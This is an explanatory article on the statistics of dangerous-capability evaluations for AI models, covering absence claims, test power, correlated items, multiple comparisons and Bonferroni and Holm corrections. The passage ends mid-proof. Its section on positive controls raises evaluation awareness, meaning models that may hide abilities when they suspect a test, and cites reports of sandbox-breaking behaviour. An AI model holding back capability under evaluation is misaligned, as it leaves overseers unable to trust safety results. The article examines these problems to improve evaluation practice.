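# Multiple comparisons and selective reporting in dangerous-capability evaluations

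## Claims that a capability is absent, and the tests behind them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and private firms run others. Many end in an absence claim, a statement that the model lacks the capability or has it only below a stated threshold. Because such a claim rests on a limited number of trials, it can be wrong by chance. The more evaluations a developer runs, the more likely at least one of them is to give a wrong answer, which statisticians call the problem of multiple comparisons. The risk grows further if the developer decides which results to report after seeing them.

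Some tests ask the model exam questions. Others give it tools and a task, such as exploiting a flaw in real software. Uplift trials compare people who work with the model to people who work without it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) describes the common question as what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. This is separate from whether the model behaves as its makers intended, because a model that follows instructions can still help someone cause harm.

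### How a result feeds a decision

Developers and governments attach consequences to capability thresholds. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled dangerous-capability testing mathematically as an early warning for policies that take effect once a model crosses a set level of danger. In practice, the levels come from developers' own frameworks. In the system card, or safety report, for the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI treated all three models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and stated that none reached High in AI self-improvement. It then matched its safeguards to these classifications. A claim that a capability is absent therefore helps determine which precautions a developer leaves out.

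Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 makes a similar claim about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which is its CB-1 level. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty" and gave the public version of the model the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in an unreleased model. A developer needs evidence that a capability is absent to state that a model falls short of a threshold, but it can state that it cannot rule the capability out simply because it lacks that evidence.

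An inability argument is the inference from a system's low evaluation scores that it is safe to release. It can form the core of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute considers inability arguments good for systems with low enough capabilities, provided the developer also explains why the evaluation was sufficient. The institute has less confidence in them as scores approach the threshold.

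A statistical test of an absence claim needs that threshold as a number, p0, the success rate at or above which the capability counts as present. Anthropic's wording of CB-2 contains no such rate. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the next model, Mythos 5.2, was also below CB-2, but asked what higher score would have triggered the threshold. Until a developer specifies that score, nobody can calculate how likely its absence claim is to be wrong.

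### Two tests with opposite starting points

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 independent attempts at breaking into a network, and decides beforehand that a success rate of 10% or more would count as having the capability. The model succeeds once. Its observed rate is 2%, but a model with a true rate of 10% might have had a bad run. The absence test starts by assuming the worst. Its null hypothesis, the statement that stands until the data count strongly enough against it, is that the true rate is at least 10%. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Here it is the chance that a model at exactly 10% succeeds once or not at all:

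0.9^50 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9^49 ≈ 0.034

Evaluators normally choose a significance level in advance, most often 5%, and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. Since 0.034 is below 0.05, this evaluator can conclude that the true rate is under 10%.

Such a test can fail in two ways. The evaluator may reject a true null hypothesis, declaring a capability absent when it is present at or above the threshold rate. The significance level caps the probability of this false certification at 5%. The evaluator may instead fail to reject a false null hypothesis, leaving a harmless model uncertified. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false by a stated amount. With 50 attempts and at most one success allowed, a model with a true rate of 2% passes 74% of the time. A model with a true rate of 5%, which is also below the threshold, passes only 28% of the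 time.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi formalise absence claims by asking when k successes in n independent trials allow an evaluator to conclude that the true success rate is below a threshold p0. They derive exact tests and power curves, corrections for testing several capabilities at once, and a sequential test that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

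Many evaluations start from the opposite null hypothesis, that the model adds no danger, which is the natural choice for a comparison. Suppose 100 volunteers attempt a laboratory task, 50 with the model and 50 without. Five succeed without it and ten succeed with it. A one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the difference is not statistically significant, and a report might state that the trial found no significant uplift. A reader could easily take that to mean the model provides no uplift. But the same data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an increase of up to 22 percentage points. If the model doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would miss the effect about 60% of the time. In this design, the 5% significance level limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed alarms like this one.

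Running too few trials leaves an evaluator unable to certify that a capability is absent if the test is designed to show absence. If the test instead starts from the null hypothesis of "no added danger", too few trials will usually produce a reassuring result, whatever the model can do, so this design rewards small samples while the first rewards larger ones.

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) does not concern dangerous capabilities, but it carefully distinguishes finding no effect from showing that there is none. Researchers re-ran AI agents' solutions under an offline policy to see whether any would lose its original verdict. None of the 281 solutions they could evaluate did, so the results did not support their registered hypothesis. They still wrote that this outcome "gives no safety assurance". Another 31 solutions had dropped out of the analysis, and those may have been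 the sensitive ones.

Equivalence testing is the counterpart of the absence test for differences. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that would still be acceptable. The standard procedure, called two one-sided tests, then tests one null hypothesis that the true difference is an increase at least as large as the margin, and another that it is a decrease at least that large. If both are rejected, the evaluator concludes that the true difference is within the margin. When each test uses the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin in both directions. If only an increase would be dangerous, the evaluator needs only the first test, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test.

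In the volunteer trial, the evaluator cannot rule out an uplift of 10 percentage points or more, because the observed increase is itself 10 points and the p-value for that margin is 0.5. With a margin of 25 points, the p-value drops to about 0.02, so the evaluator could correctly claim that the uplift is smaller than 25 points, but few people would find that reassuring. The conclusion depends mostly on the margin, which has to be chosen on grounds other than statistics.

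*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems that support medical decisions, applies the same method. It uses a one-sided test to compare each measure with its threshold, and gives a verdict of "inconclusive" when the confidence interval includes the threshold. Dangerous-capability reports would benefit from this third verdict because it would let them describe the results of small trials accurately. But statistical testing of any kind is still uncommon in AI evaluation. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that only 16% of the studies in one review used statistical methods when comparing models.

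### What a run without successes proves

Zero successes is the most reassuring result an evaluation can produce, and the arithmetic behind it is short. If a model succeeds with probability p on each trial, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. This is the probability of false certification for a model whose true rate is p. To hold it to 5% for a model with a true rate of 1%, the evaluator needs

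0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

which means 299 clean trials. For a true rate of 0.1% the same calculation gives 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the required number is three divided by the rate.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a single-author preprint from a company laboratory, applies this formula to the sizes of eight public test suites. Most of those suites count harmful outputs rather than successes at a task, but the same formula applies. The table gives Kaur's figures for the probability that a model with a given true event rate produces no events during testing, and for the number of event-free trials needed to lower that probability to 5%.

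| True rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

The largest suite in the comparison has 2,100 items. One can also solve the formula for the rate p to find which rates a clean result excludes. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Setting (1 − p)^520 equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.57%, or about one in 174. A developer whose model produces no harmful output on AdvBench can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, but not that it is zero.

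Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change a reader's belief, comparing a harm rate of 0.1% with a rate half as large. Zero harms in 520 prompts is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one. A reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of about 44%, only slightly below the original 50%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result divides the odds on the higher rate by almost 14. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of today's size are adequate for common harms. For harms rarer than about 0.0014%, even 100,000 prompts with no harms would not halve the odds on the higher rate relative to one half as large, and developers would have to rely on other evidence. Kaur concedes that it is unknown whether any catastrophic misuse is that rare.

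Kaur finds that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries more evidence than a run with one observed harm. This is easy to over-read. A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harms in 520 prompts, so a single harm is also evidence of a lower rate, though weaker than a clean run.

Requiring zero successes reduces a test's power. With a 1% threshold, a model whose true success rate is 0.1% has no successes in 299 trials only 74% of the time. If the evaluator allows one success, the test needs 473 trials, and the same model passes 92% of the time. With fewer than 299 trials, no outcome can establish a rate under 1% at the 5% level, so the test has zero power even for a model with no capability. For example, 100 independent trials without a success still leave an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate.

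Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Their abstract does not name the evaluations, and the result must depend a good deal on how one translates a policy claim into a value of p0. Given the calculations above, though, the finding is unsurprising for any evaluation with a few hundred trials or fewer and a threshold near 1%.

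Comparing two models' harm rates takes far more data than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. Kaur estimates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. AdvBench's 520 prompts give a 22.6% chance of detecting that difference, although they are more than enough to exclude a 1% rate in a single model. Whether a benchmark is "underpowered" therefore depends on which of these two purposes it is used for.

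### Correlated items

All of these numbers assume independent trials, and real test items seldom meet that condition. Benchmark writers produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that fails one version of a task will probably fail its near-copies. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of items in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With clusters of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 520 prompts carry the information of about 274. That is fewer than the 299 which a 1% threshold requires.

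Kaur rightly warns that putting this reduced number into the zero-success formula gives only a rough guide. For a model with a true rate of 1%, this approximation gives a false-certification probability of 6.4%. A beta-binomial model, which represents the clustering directly, gives about 2.6% with the same inputs. Independent prompts would have given 0.5%, so by either method modest clustering multiplies the probability of false certification several times.

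The unit of counting matters as much as the correlation. Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert to a model as one trial if the expert shapes each message in light of the last reply. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* similarly counts by task, because several solutions can belong to the same task. Even if none of 91 independent tasks produced an event, the upper limit on the event rate would still be 3.24%.

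### Positive controls and elicitation

A long run of failures has two possible explanations. The model may lack the capability, or the procedure may have been incapable of bringing it out. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a positive control: a model known to have the capability, which goes through the same procedure. Kaur expresses the point with two rates. Let q1 be the probability that the procedure elicits the harmful behaviour from a dangerous model, and q0 the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. After n failed attempts, the evidence for danger relative to safety is

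[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

If q1 is 90% and q0 is 10%, one failed campaign divides the odds of danger by nine. If both are 90%, a failed campaign leaves the odds unchanged, even though the success rate is high. Developers often have suitable reference models, but according to Kaur almost none report how often the procedure succeeded on them.

A weak test procedure can badly mislead an evaluator. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case involving CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer-overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. Another team then built new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and a way of working, and the same model exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. An evaluator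 with a threshold rate of 10% could have run thousands of trials on the original set-up and certified with great confidence that the capability was absent, because more trials narrow the interval around an estimate but don't correct for weak scaffolding.

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, infer that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on capability, never upper ones. They soften this for human misuse, where evaluators need only find more of what a model can do than an attacker could. A claim that a capability is absent can then hold relative to a stated level of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and training that the evaluators used to bring out the model's full ability. Evaluators also have to distinguish inability from refusal. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the outside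 testers both the production version and an unreleased variant without biological safeguards.

A positive control is less useful if the target model behaves differently once it recognises a test. The reference model may show its ability freely while the target holds back, in which case q1 overstates what the procedure would detect in the target. Recent models give more reason for this concern. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Neither observation proves that the models hid any ability.

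Even with perfect elicitation, a test bounds only what its tasks measure. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a capability over a whole family of tasks, and any evaluation samples only part of that family. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from the family, the results support a claim about the model's average performance across it, without assumptions about the model's internal workings. The results don't by themselves establish a claim about every task, because the exceptions may all be among tasks that nobody tried. Wu and colleagues prove that, for broad classes of models, no feasible number of queries can rule this out without further knowledge of how the model relates to the tasks. If the claim is that a capability is absent, the exceptions would be the few tasks at which the model succeeds.

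## When errors add up across evaluations

A significance level of 5% limits the risk of false certification in one test. A developer that evaluates a model for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities runs many tests, and its report may contain an absence claim for each. A family is a set of tests whose errors statisticians want to limit together. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis in the family. For absence tests, it is the probability of at least one false certification.

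Suppose a model has all m of the capabilities under test, and each test wrongly certifies absence with probability α. A single test avoids this error with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, all m avoid it with probability (1 − α)^m, so the probability of at least one false certification is

FWER = 1 − (1 − α)^m

With α at 5%, the formula gives a 23% chance of at least one error for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Medicines regulators apply the same formula to drug trials, where the error is concluding that a drug has an effect it lacks. The European medicines agency's guidance, *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), gives 12% for five independent tests at 2.5% each. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives about 22% for ten such tests.

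Only true null hypotheses count towards m. If the model has just three of ten capabilities, the other seven tests cannot produce a false certification, and the rate is 14%. The evaluator doesn't know how many capabilities are present, so EMEA asks for control in the "strong sense", meaning the limit holds whichever null hypotheses are true.

The formula also describes a worst case, in which every capability is exactly at its threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% passes the 50-attempt break-in test 3.4% of the time, and ten such tests have a 29% chance of producing at least one false certification. If the model's true rate is 20% in all ten domains, the chance of at least one false certification falls to 0.2%. Running many tests therefore raises the risk of a false certification most when a model is close to several thresholds.

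### What dependence changes

If a model is at the threshold in all ten domains, ten tests at the 5% level produce an average of 0.5 false certifications per report. Dependence between the tests doesn't change this average, but it does change how the errors are spread across reports. If the ten tests always agree, 95% of reports contain no false certifications and 5% contain ten. If the tests are independent, about 40% of reports contain at least one false certification, and most of those contain only one or two.

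Between these extremes, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of normally distributed test results gives a familywise error rate of about 25%. The FDA notes that correlated endpoints still inflate the error rate, but potentially by less than independent ones. The rate can also exceed the independent figure, reaching 50% for ten tests if no two ever err together. This is the maximum, because the probability of at least one error cannot exceed the expected number of errors.

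The correlation that matters is between the tests' chance errors, and testing related capabilities does not by itself create it. Two batches of independent attempts have independent errors even if both tasks require the same skill. Errors become correlated when tests share tasks, graders or a specially trained version of the model. Weak scaffolding shared by ten tests is a worse problem, because it can lead to wrong certifications on all ten at once, and adjusting for the number of tests does not fix this.

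### Separate claims

Whether these errors call for a correction depends on what the developer wants to claim. Suppose it tests ten domains and publishes an absence claim for each domain where the test supports one. Each test then adds another chance of a false claim, and the familywise error rate grows as the formula describes. To hold it at 5%, the developer has to make each test stricter. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests.

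A reader who relies on only one of the claims has less need of the correction. If someone is deciding on biological safeguards, the risk that the biology claim is false is at most 5%, whether the developer tested one other domain or fifty, provided the reader didn't single out that claim because of its result. But many readers of a safety report do need the correction, because they rely on the whole list or because a single false entry would be a disaster for them.

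### A joint claim

A developer can instead make a single claim, that the model lacks all ten capabilities, and make it only if all ten tests certify absence. OpenAI's statement that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High in AI self-improvement has this form, with models in place of capabilities. Berger (1980; journal version 1982) proved in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* that such a rule needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

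The null hypothesis of the joint claim is that the model has at least one of the m capabilities. Suppose that is true, and call one of the capabilities it has i. The developer makes the joint claim only if every test certifies absence, including the test for i. The probability that all of them do so cannot be larger than the probability that this one does:

P(all m tests certify absence) ≤ P(test i certifies absence) ≤ α

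The argument holds for any number of tests and any dependence between them. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the null hypothesis is the union of the individual null hypotheses, and the evaluator rejects it only when every test rejects, which is the intersection of the individual rejection regions.

Berger also showed that, under mild conditions, the error rate can get arbitrarily close to α. The worst case is a product that just fails one standard and comfortably meets all the others. In an AI evaluation, this would be a model at the threshold for one capability and far below it for the other nine. If the model were at the threshold for two capabilities, and those tests were independent, both would certify absence only 0.25% of the time. Adding a Bonferroni correction for ten tests would lower the limit on the joint error rate to 0.5%, but it would also reject more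 models that are harmless.

Berger's example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. Some measurements are continuous and others are counts, and he thought a realistic joint model of all nine would be very difficult to build. The rule avoids this problem because it requires only the distribution of each test by itself, as the lecture notes *Most Powerful Tests, Size of Union-Intersection and Intersection-Union Tests, p-Values* (2020) point out. An AI evaluator could likewise combine an exam, a set of hacking tasks and an uplift trial without estimating how their results correlate.

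Requiring a model to pass every test reduces power. If ten independent tests each have 90% power, a harmless model passes all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). For it to pass all ten 80% of the time, each test would need almost 98% power. If the tests are dependent, the overall power can be higher or lower. EMEA gives the worst-case probability of failing at least one test as the sum of the individual probabilities of failing to reject, which is 100% for ten tests at 10% each. Regulators accept this trade-off for drugs that must work on two measures at once. The FDA describes it as a lower chance of a wrong conclusion and a higher chance of missing a real benefit.

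Running more attempts makes a model with a low success rate much more likely to get every certificate. With the 50-attempt test, a model with a true success rate of 2% in all ten domains would get all ten certificates only 5% of the time. With 103 attempts per domain and up to five successes allowed, the same model would get all ten 84% of the time, and the chance of false certification in each test stays below 5%.

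A more sophisticated test might recover some power from the same data. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, constructed one for normally distributed data that has more power than the standard test and the same maximum error rate. But Berger had already used a theorem of Erich Lehmann's to show that, under certain conditions, the standard test is the most powerful among tests in which a better result never turns acceptance into rejection. Where those conditions hold, a more powerful test would sometimes pass one model and fail another that looked safer on every measure, which a developer would find hard to defend.

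The guarantee also depends on the developer accepting an all-or-nothing outcome. If nine of ten tests certify absence and the developer publishes those nine claims, it is in practice claiming whatever it can, and its familywise error rate is again as high as 40%. EMEA exempts the joint rule from correction because the rule leaves no opportunity to select the most favourable result.

### Searching for harm

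When the null hypothesis is that the model adds no danger, correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes real danger easier to miss. Suppose an evaluator compares people with and without the model in ten domains and raises an alarm if any comparison shows a significant increase. The overall null hypothesis is that the model adds no danger in any domain. Statisticians call this a union-intersection test because the overall null hypothesis is the intersection of the ten individual ones, and its rejection region is the union of theirs. If the tests are independent and each uses a 5% significance level, a model that adds no danger anywhere has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm without a correction.

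Dividing the significance level by ten brings this down to about 5%, but it also makes a real danger harder to detect. Suppose the model truly increases success in one domain by 2.5 standard errors, the standard error being the typical chance variation in the estimated difference. At the 5% level, a one-sided test requires an observed increase of at least 1.645 standard errors, and its power is

Φ(2.5 − 1.645) ≈ 80%

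where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 0.5%, the requirement rises to 2.576 standard errors, and the power is

Φ(2.5 − 2.576) ≈ 47%

The probability of a missed alarm rises from about 20% to 53%. With twenty comparisons instead of ten, it would be 62%. The evaluator would need about 1.9 times as many participants to regain the original power at the 0.5% level.

This gives a developer a way to make a reassuring result more likely. Uplift trials often measure several outcomes, as OpenAI's did in 2024. If the developer adds nine outcomes on which it expects no effect and corrects for all ten, the chance of detecting the effect on the outcome that matters falls from 80% to 47%. The correction would also make the report look more rigorous. When the developer instead makes separate claims of absence, extra tests and a correction make it harder to get the result it wants.

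Drug regulators have faced the same asymmetry. When a trial uses many tests to flag possible harms, EMEA calls adjustment "counterproductive for considerations of safety". It says a substantial difference in a serious side effect raises concern whatever its p-value. But it accepts that individual unadjusted flags are unreliable, and that their importance depends on what is already known about the drug. If a safety measure is part of the evidence for a formal claim, EMEA treats it like any other measure. FDA likewise applies its multiplicity rules to safety outcomes that a sponsor assesses with formal hypothesis tests.

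The reasoning applies well to AI, as long as evaluators treat an uncorrected alarm as a reason to investigate. Suppose an evaluator runs a separate trial in each of ten domains at the 5% level, and repeats any trial that raises an alarm with new participants. A harmless domain has a 0.25% chance of raising an alarm both times, so ten harmless domains have about a 2.5% chance of producing a confirmed false alarm. This procedure confirms a real effect of 2.5 standard errors 65% of the time, compared with 47% for a single corrected trial. The drawback is that evaluators would have to run the repeat trials, an average of one for every two reports if all ten domains were harmless, and keep precautions in place in the meantime.

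Some methodological advice for AI trials doesn't make this distinction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), written for trials of AI's effects on people in any field, recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for novel claims about AI's impact, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. This threshold is sensible protection against exaggerated claims about productivity. In a one-sided search for harm, however, it is as strict as a Bonferroni correction for ten tests and loses as much power, even if the trial has only one outcome. The guidelines soften this effect by asking researchers to report exact p-values and confidence intervals, and to grade the strength of evidence instead of calling it significant or not.

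### Drawing the family

A correction depends on the number of tests in the family, which is partly a choice. Suppose a developer tests three models for five capabilities in each of four domains, and makes a separate absence claim for each model and capability. It could group these 60 tests into families in several ways. The table is based on a 1% threshold rate, independent trials with no successes allowed, and a Bonferroni correction within each family. The overall risk is for models that are at the threshold in all 60 tests, and the last column is the chance of certifying a harmless model with a true rate of 0.1%.

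| Family | Tests per family | Level per test | Clean trials per test | Risk of a false claim anywhere in the report | Chance of certifying a harmless model, per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 5% | 299 | 95% | 74% |
| One model in one domain | 5 | 1% | 459 | 45% | 63% |
| One domain, all models | 15 | 0.33% | 568 | 18% | 57% |
| One model, all domains | 20 | 0.25% | 597 | 14% | 55% |
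| The whole report | 60 | 0.083% | 706 | 5% | 49% |

When the whole report is treated as one family, the number of clean trials required per test grows only with the logarithm of the family's size, so covering 60 claims takes 2.4 times as many trials per test as covering one. A more serious drawback is that a harmless model is less likely to be certified, although the developer can improve its chances by running longer tests that allow a few successes.

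A larger family isn't always better, however. In *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, Benjamini and Bogomolov (2018) cite Bradley Efron's result that pooling distinct families can hide real effects in families that contain many of them and produce too many false ones in families that contain few. They also describe a study of 448,293 genetic variants and 31,622 points in the brain, in which researchers could reasonably define a family for each gene or for each point, depending on the question they wanted to answer.

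*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is an example of grouping tests by claim. It examines whether models refuse more requests when an image is attached, even a blank one. On three of four commercially hosted models, a blank image raised refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests by 23 to 51 percentage points. The paper sorts 69 tests into nine families, one for each claim, regardless of which table a result appears in. The primary family contains the same comparison on all ten models tested, including those that showed no effect. Another family was created because one important test had not belonged to any family and so had not been corrected for multiple comparisons.

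Correction changed the significance of only two of the 69 tests, and 36 remained significant even when the researchers treated all 69 as a single family. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on how the tests are grouped, though the two marginal results do. One had a p-value of 0.0117, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction in a family of up to four tests, but not five. Zhang and colleagues placed it in a family of ten and reported it as non-significant.

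They also admit that they defined all the families after taking the measurements, although they had recorded some individual predictions before running the tests. This did little harm because the effects were so large, but when an evaluation's results lie near a threshold, a developer who defines the families afterwards can decide which claims remain significant after correction.

Choosing which families of tests to examine after seeing the data causes a related problem. Benjamini and Bogomolov give an example with 100 families of two tests each, in which every null hypothesis is true. A researcher selects only the families containing a p-value below 0.05 and applies a Bonferroni correction within each. About a tenth of the families are selected, and on average about 51% of those contain a false rejection, whereas the rate for any family fixed in advance would be 5%. Benjamini and Bogomolov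 correct for this by multiplying the significance level by the proportion of families selected.

Zhang and colleagues rightly do not expect a correction for multiple comparisons to help with their negative findings, because a stricter test cannot make a non-significant result significant. Where they found no significant effect, they instead report the size of effect that the data rule out, about 11 percentage points in one case.

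### Are families arbitrary?

The same p-value can be significant in a family of four tests and non-significant in a family of five, so one may doubt that the family reflects anything in the world. A developer could shrink its families by publishing a separate report for each domain, without changing any results. There is also no obvious limit to how large a family should be. If all the tests in a report belong together, perhaps all the tests that the developer runs in a year do too, or all the tests in the industry.

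The best reply is that the decision determines which tests form a family. *Regulatory issues with multiplicity in drug approval* (2018) treats multiplicity as a problem when it raises the probability of a false-positive decision. On this view, the relevant questions are which combinations of test results would lead to a given action and how often that action would be wrong. If a developer will drop a set of precautions only when tests indicate that all ten capabilities are absent, the decision is a joint claim and needs no correction. If it will drop them when any one of the ten tests indicates absence, all ten tests belong to one family and correction is essential. This is true even if the results are split between several reports.

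This reply removes most of the arbitrariness, but people can still disagree about which decision matters. A developer that chooses biological and cyber safeguards separately may see two decisions, each with a 5% risk. A government worried about any dangerous release would count them as one decision, and might want to include other developers' models. The familywise error rate also counts every false certification equally, although missing the ability to design a novel pathogen would be far worse than missing a modest hacking skill. An evaluator can allow a smaller share of the total error for the most dangerous capabilities, but statistics cannot determine how much smaller.

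Developers' safety frameworks already partly determine how to define the families, because they specify which safeguards each capability threshold requires. A developer could derive its families from its framework before testing begins, and an outside reader could then check that they match the final report's claims that a capability is absent.

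## Bonferroni, Holm and other corrections

Once a developer decides which tests belong to a family, it needs a procedure that limits the family's error rate. Procedures differ in how often harmless models fail to get a certificate, and in the assumptions they require about how the tests' errors are related.

Suppose a developer tests a model for six capabilities, each with a threshold rate of 1%, and will publish a separate absence claim wherever a test supports one. The model never succeeds, but the tests range from 160 to 550 independent attempts. With no successes in n attempts, the p-value is 0.99^n. The last three columns of the table give the limit each p-value has to meet under three common procedures.

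| Clean trials | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 469 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 449 | 0.011 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 412 | 0.016 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 349 | 0.03 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 160 | 0.20 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without any correction, the developer would certify five absences, because five of the p-values are below 0.05.

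### Dividing the error rate

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests m, so an evaluator certifies that a capability is absent only if the test's p-value is at most α/m. In the example, the threshold is 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, and only the test with p = 0.004 meets it.

The correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never larger than the sum of their probabilities, a fact called the union bound. If the model has m0 of the m capabilities, then

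P(at least one false certification) ≤ m0 × α/m ≤ α

This holds however the tests' errors are related. It does require each p-value to be valid by itself.

Bonferroni is more conservative when test results tend to agree. With six independent tests and all six capabilities at their thresholds, the familywise error rate is 4.9%, just under the permitted 5%. If the six tests always agreed, the rate would be 0.83%. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper on noticing when an AI agent's performance drops, describes Bonferroni as "extremely conservative" in practice. That is fair for the paper's own problem, in which the same test runs repeatedly on overlapping data and the results mostly agree.

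The Šidák correction is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. It assumes the tests are independent and solves 1 − (1 − α*)^m = α for the level of each test, α*. With α = 0.05 and six tests, α* is 0.0085, and one capability can still be certified as absent at that level. For ten zero-success tests at a 1% threshold, the correction reduces the number of trials per test from 528 to 525.

If the developer gives the most dangerous of the six capabilities a smaller share of the error, say 0.1%, each of the others can have 0.98%. The developer would then need 688 trials without a success for the most dangerous capability, compared with 477 under equal shares, and 461 for each of the others.

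The divisor should include only tests that could each cause the wrong decision. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, gives an example from product experiments at Spotify. A company launches a change if at least one of two success measures improves and all ten guardrails, which check for damage, pass. The divisor is then two, so each success measure is tested at a level of 2.5%, whereas dividing by all twelve would leave about 0.4%. Schultzberg counts a launch as correct if a success measure truly improved, even when a guardrail passed by mistake. That doesn't carry over to safety, where an evaluator would count the mistaken pass as a serious error. The reasoning behind joint claims still limits the probability of that error to 5%.

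Schultzberg's best argument for Bonferroni is that it also gives confidence intervals. An evaluator can replace 5% with 0.83% in the zero-success formula to get upper bounds on the six rates of 0.87%, 1.02%, 1.06%, 1.16%, 1.36% and 2.95%, with 95% confidence that all six hold together. Three of the capabilities that Bonferroni failed to certify have bounds only slightly above the 1% threshold, which a reader could not learn from a list of passes and failures.

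### Holm's step-down procedure

Sture Holm published a procedure in 1979 that lets an evaluator certify the absence of every capability that Bonferroni would, and often more, without extra assumptions. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m. If it is no larger than α/m, the evaluator certifies that the corresponding capability is absent and compares the next p-value with α/(m − 1), then the next with α/(m − 2), and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and certifies nothing further.

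In the example, the four smallest p-values are below their Holm limits (0.004 against 0.0083, 0.009 against 0.0100, 0.011 against 0.0125 and 0.016 against 0.0167). The fifth, 0.03, exceeds its limit of 0.0250. An evaluator can therefore certify four absences with Holm but only one with Bonferroni.

It may seem suspicious that the limits can loosen without raising the error rate, but the proof is short. Suppose Holm's procedure makes at least one false certification, and consider the first of them. Every earlier certification was correct, so at that step all m0 capabilities that the model really has were still awaiting a decision. The limit was α divided by the number still waiting, and so was at most α/m0. A false certification can therefore happen only if at least one of those m0 capabilities has a p-value of α/m0 or less. By the union bound,

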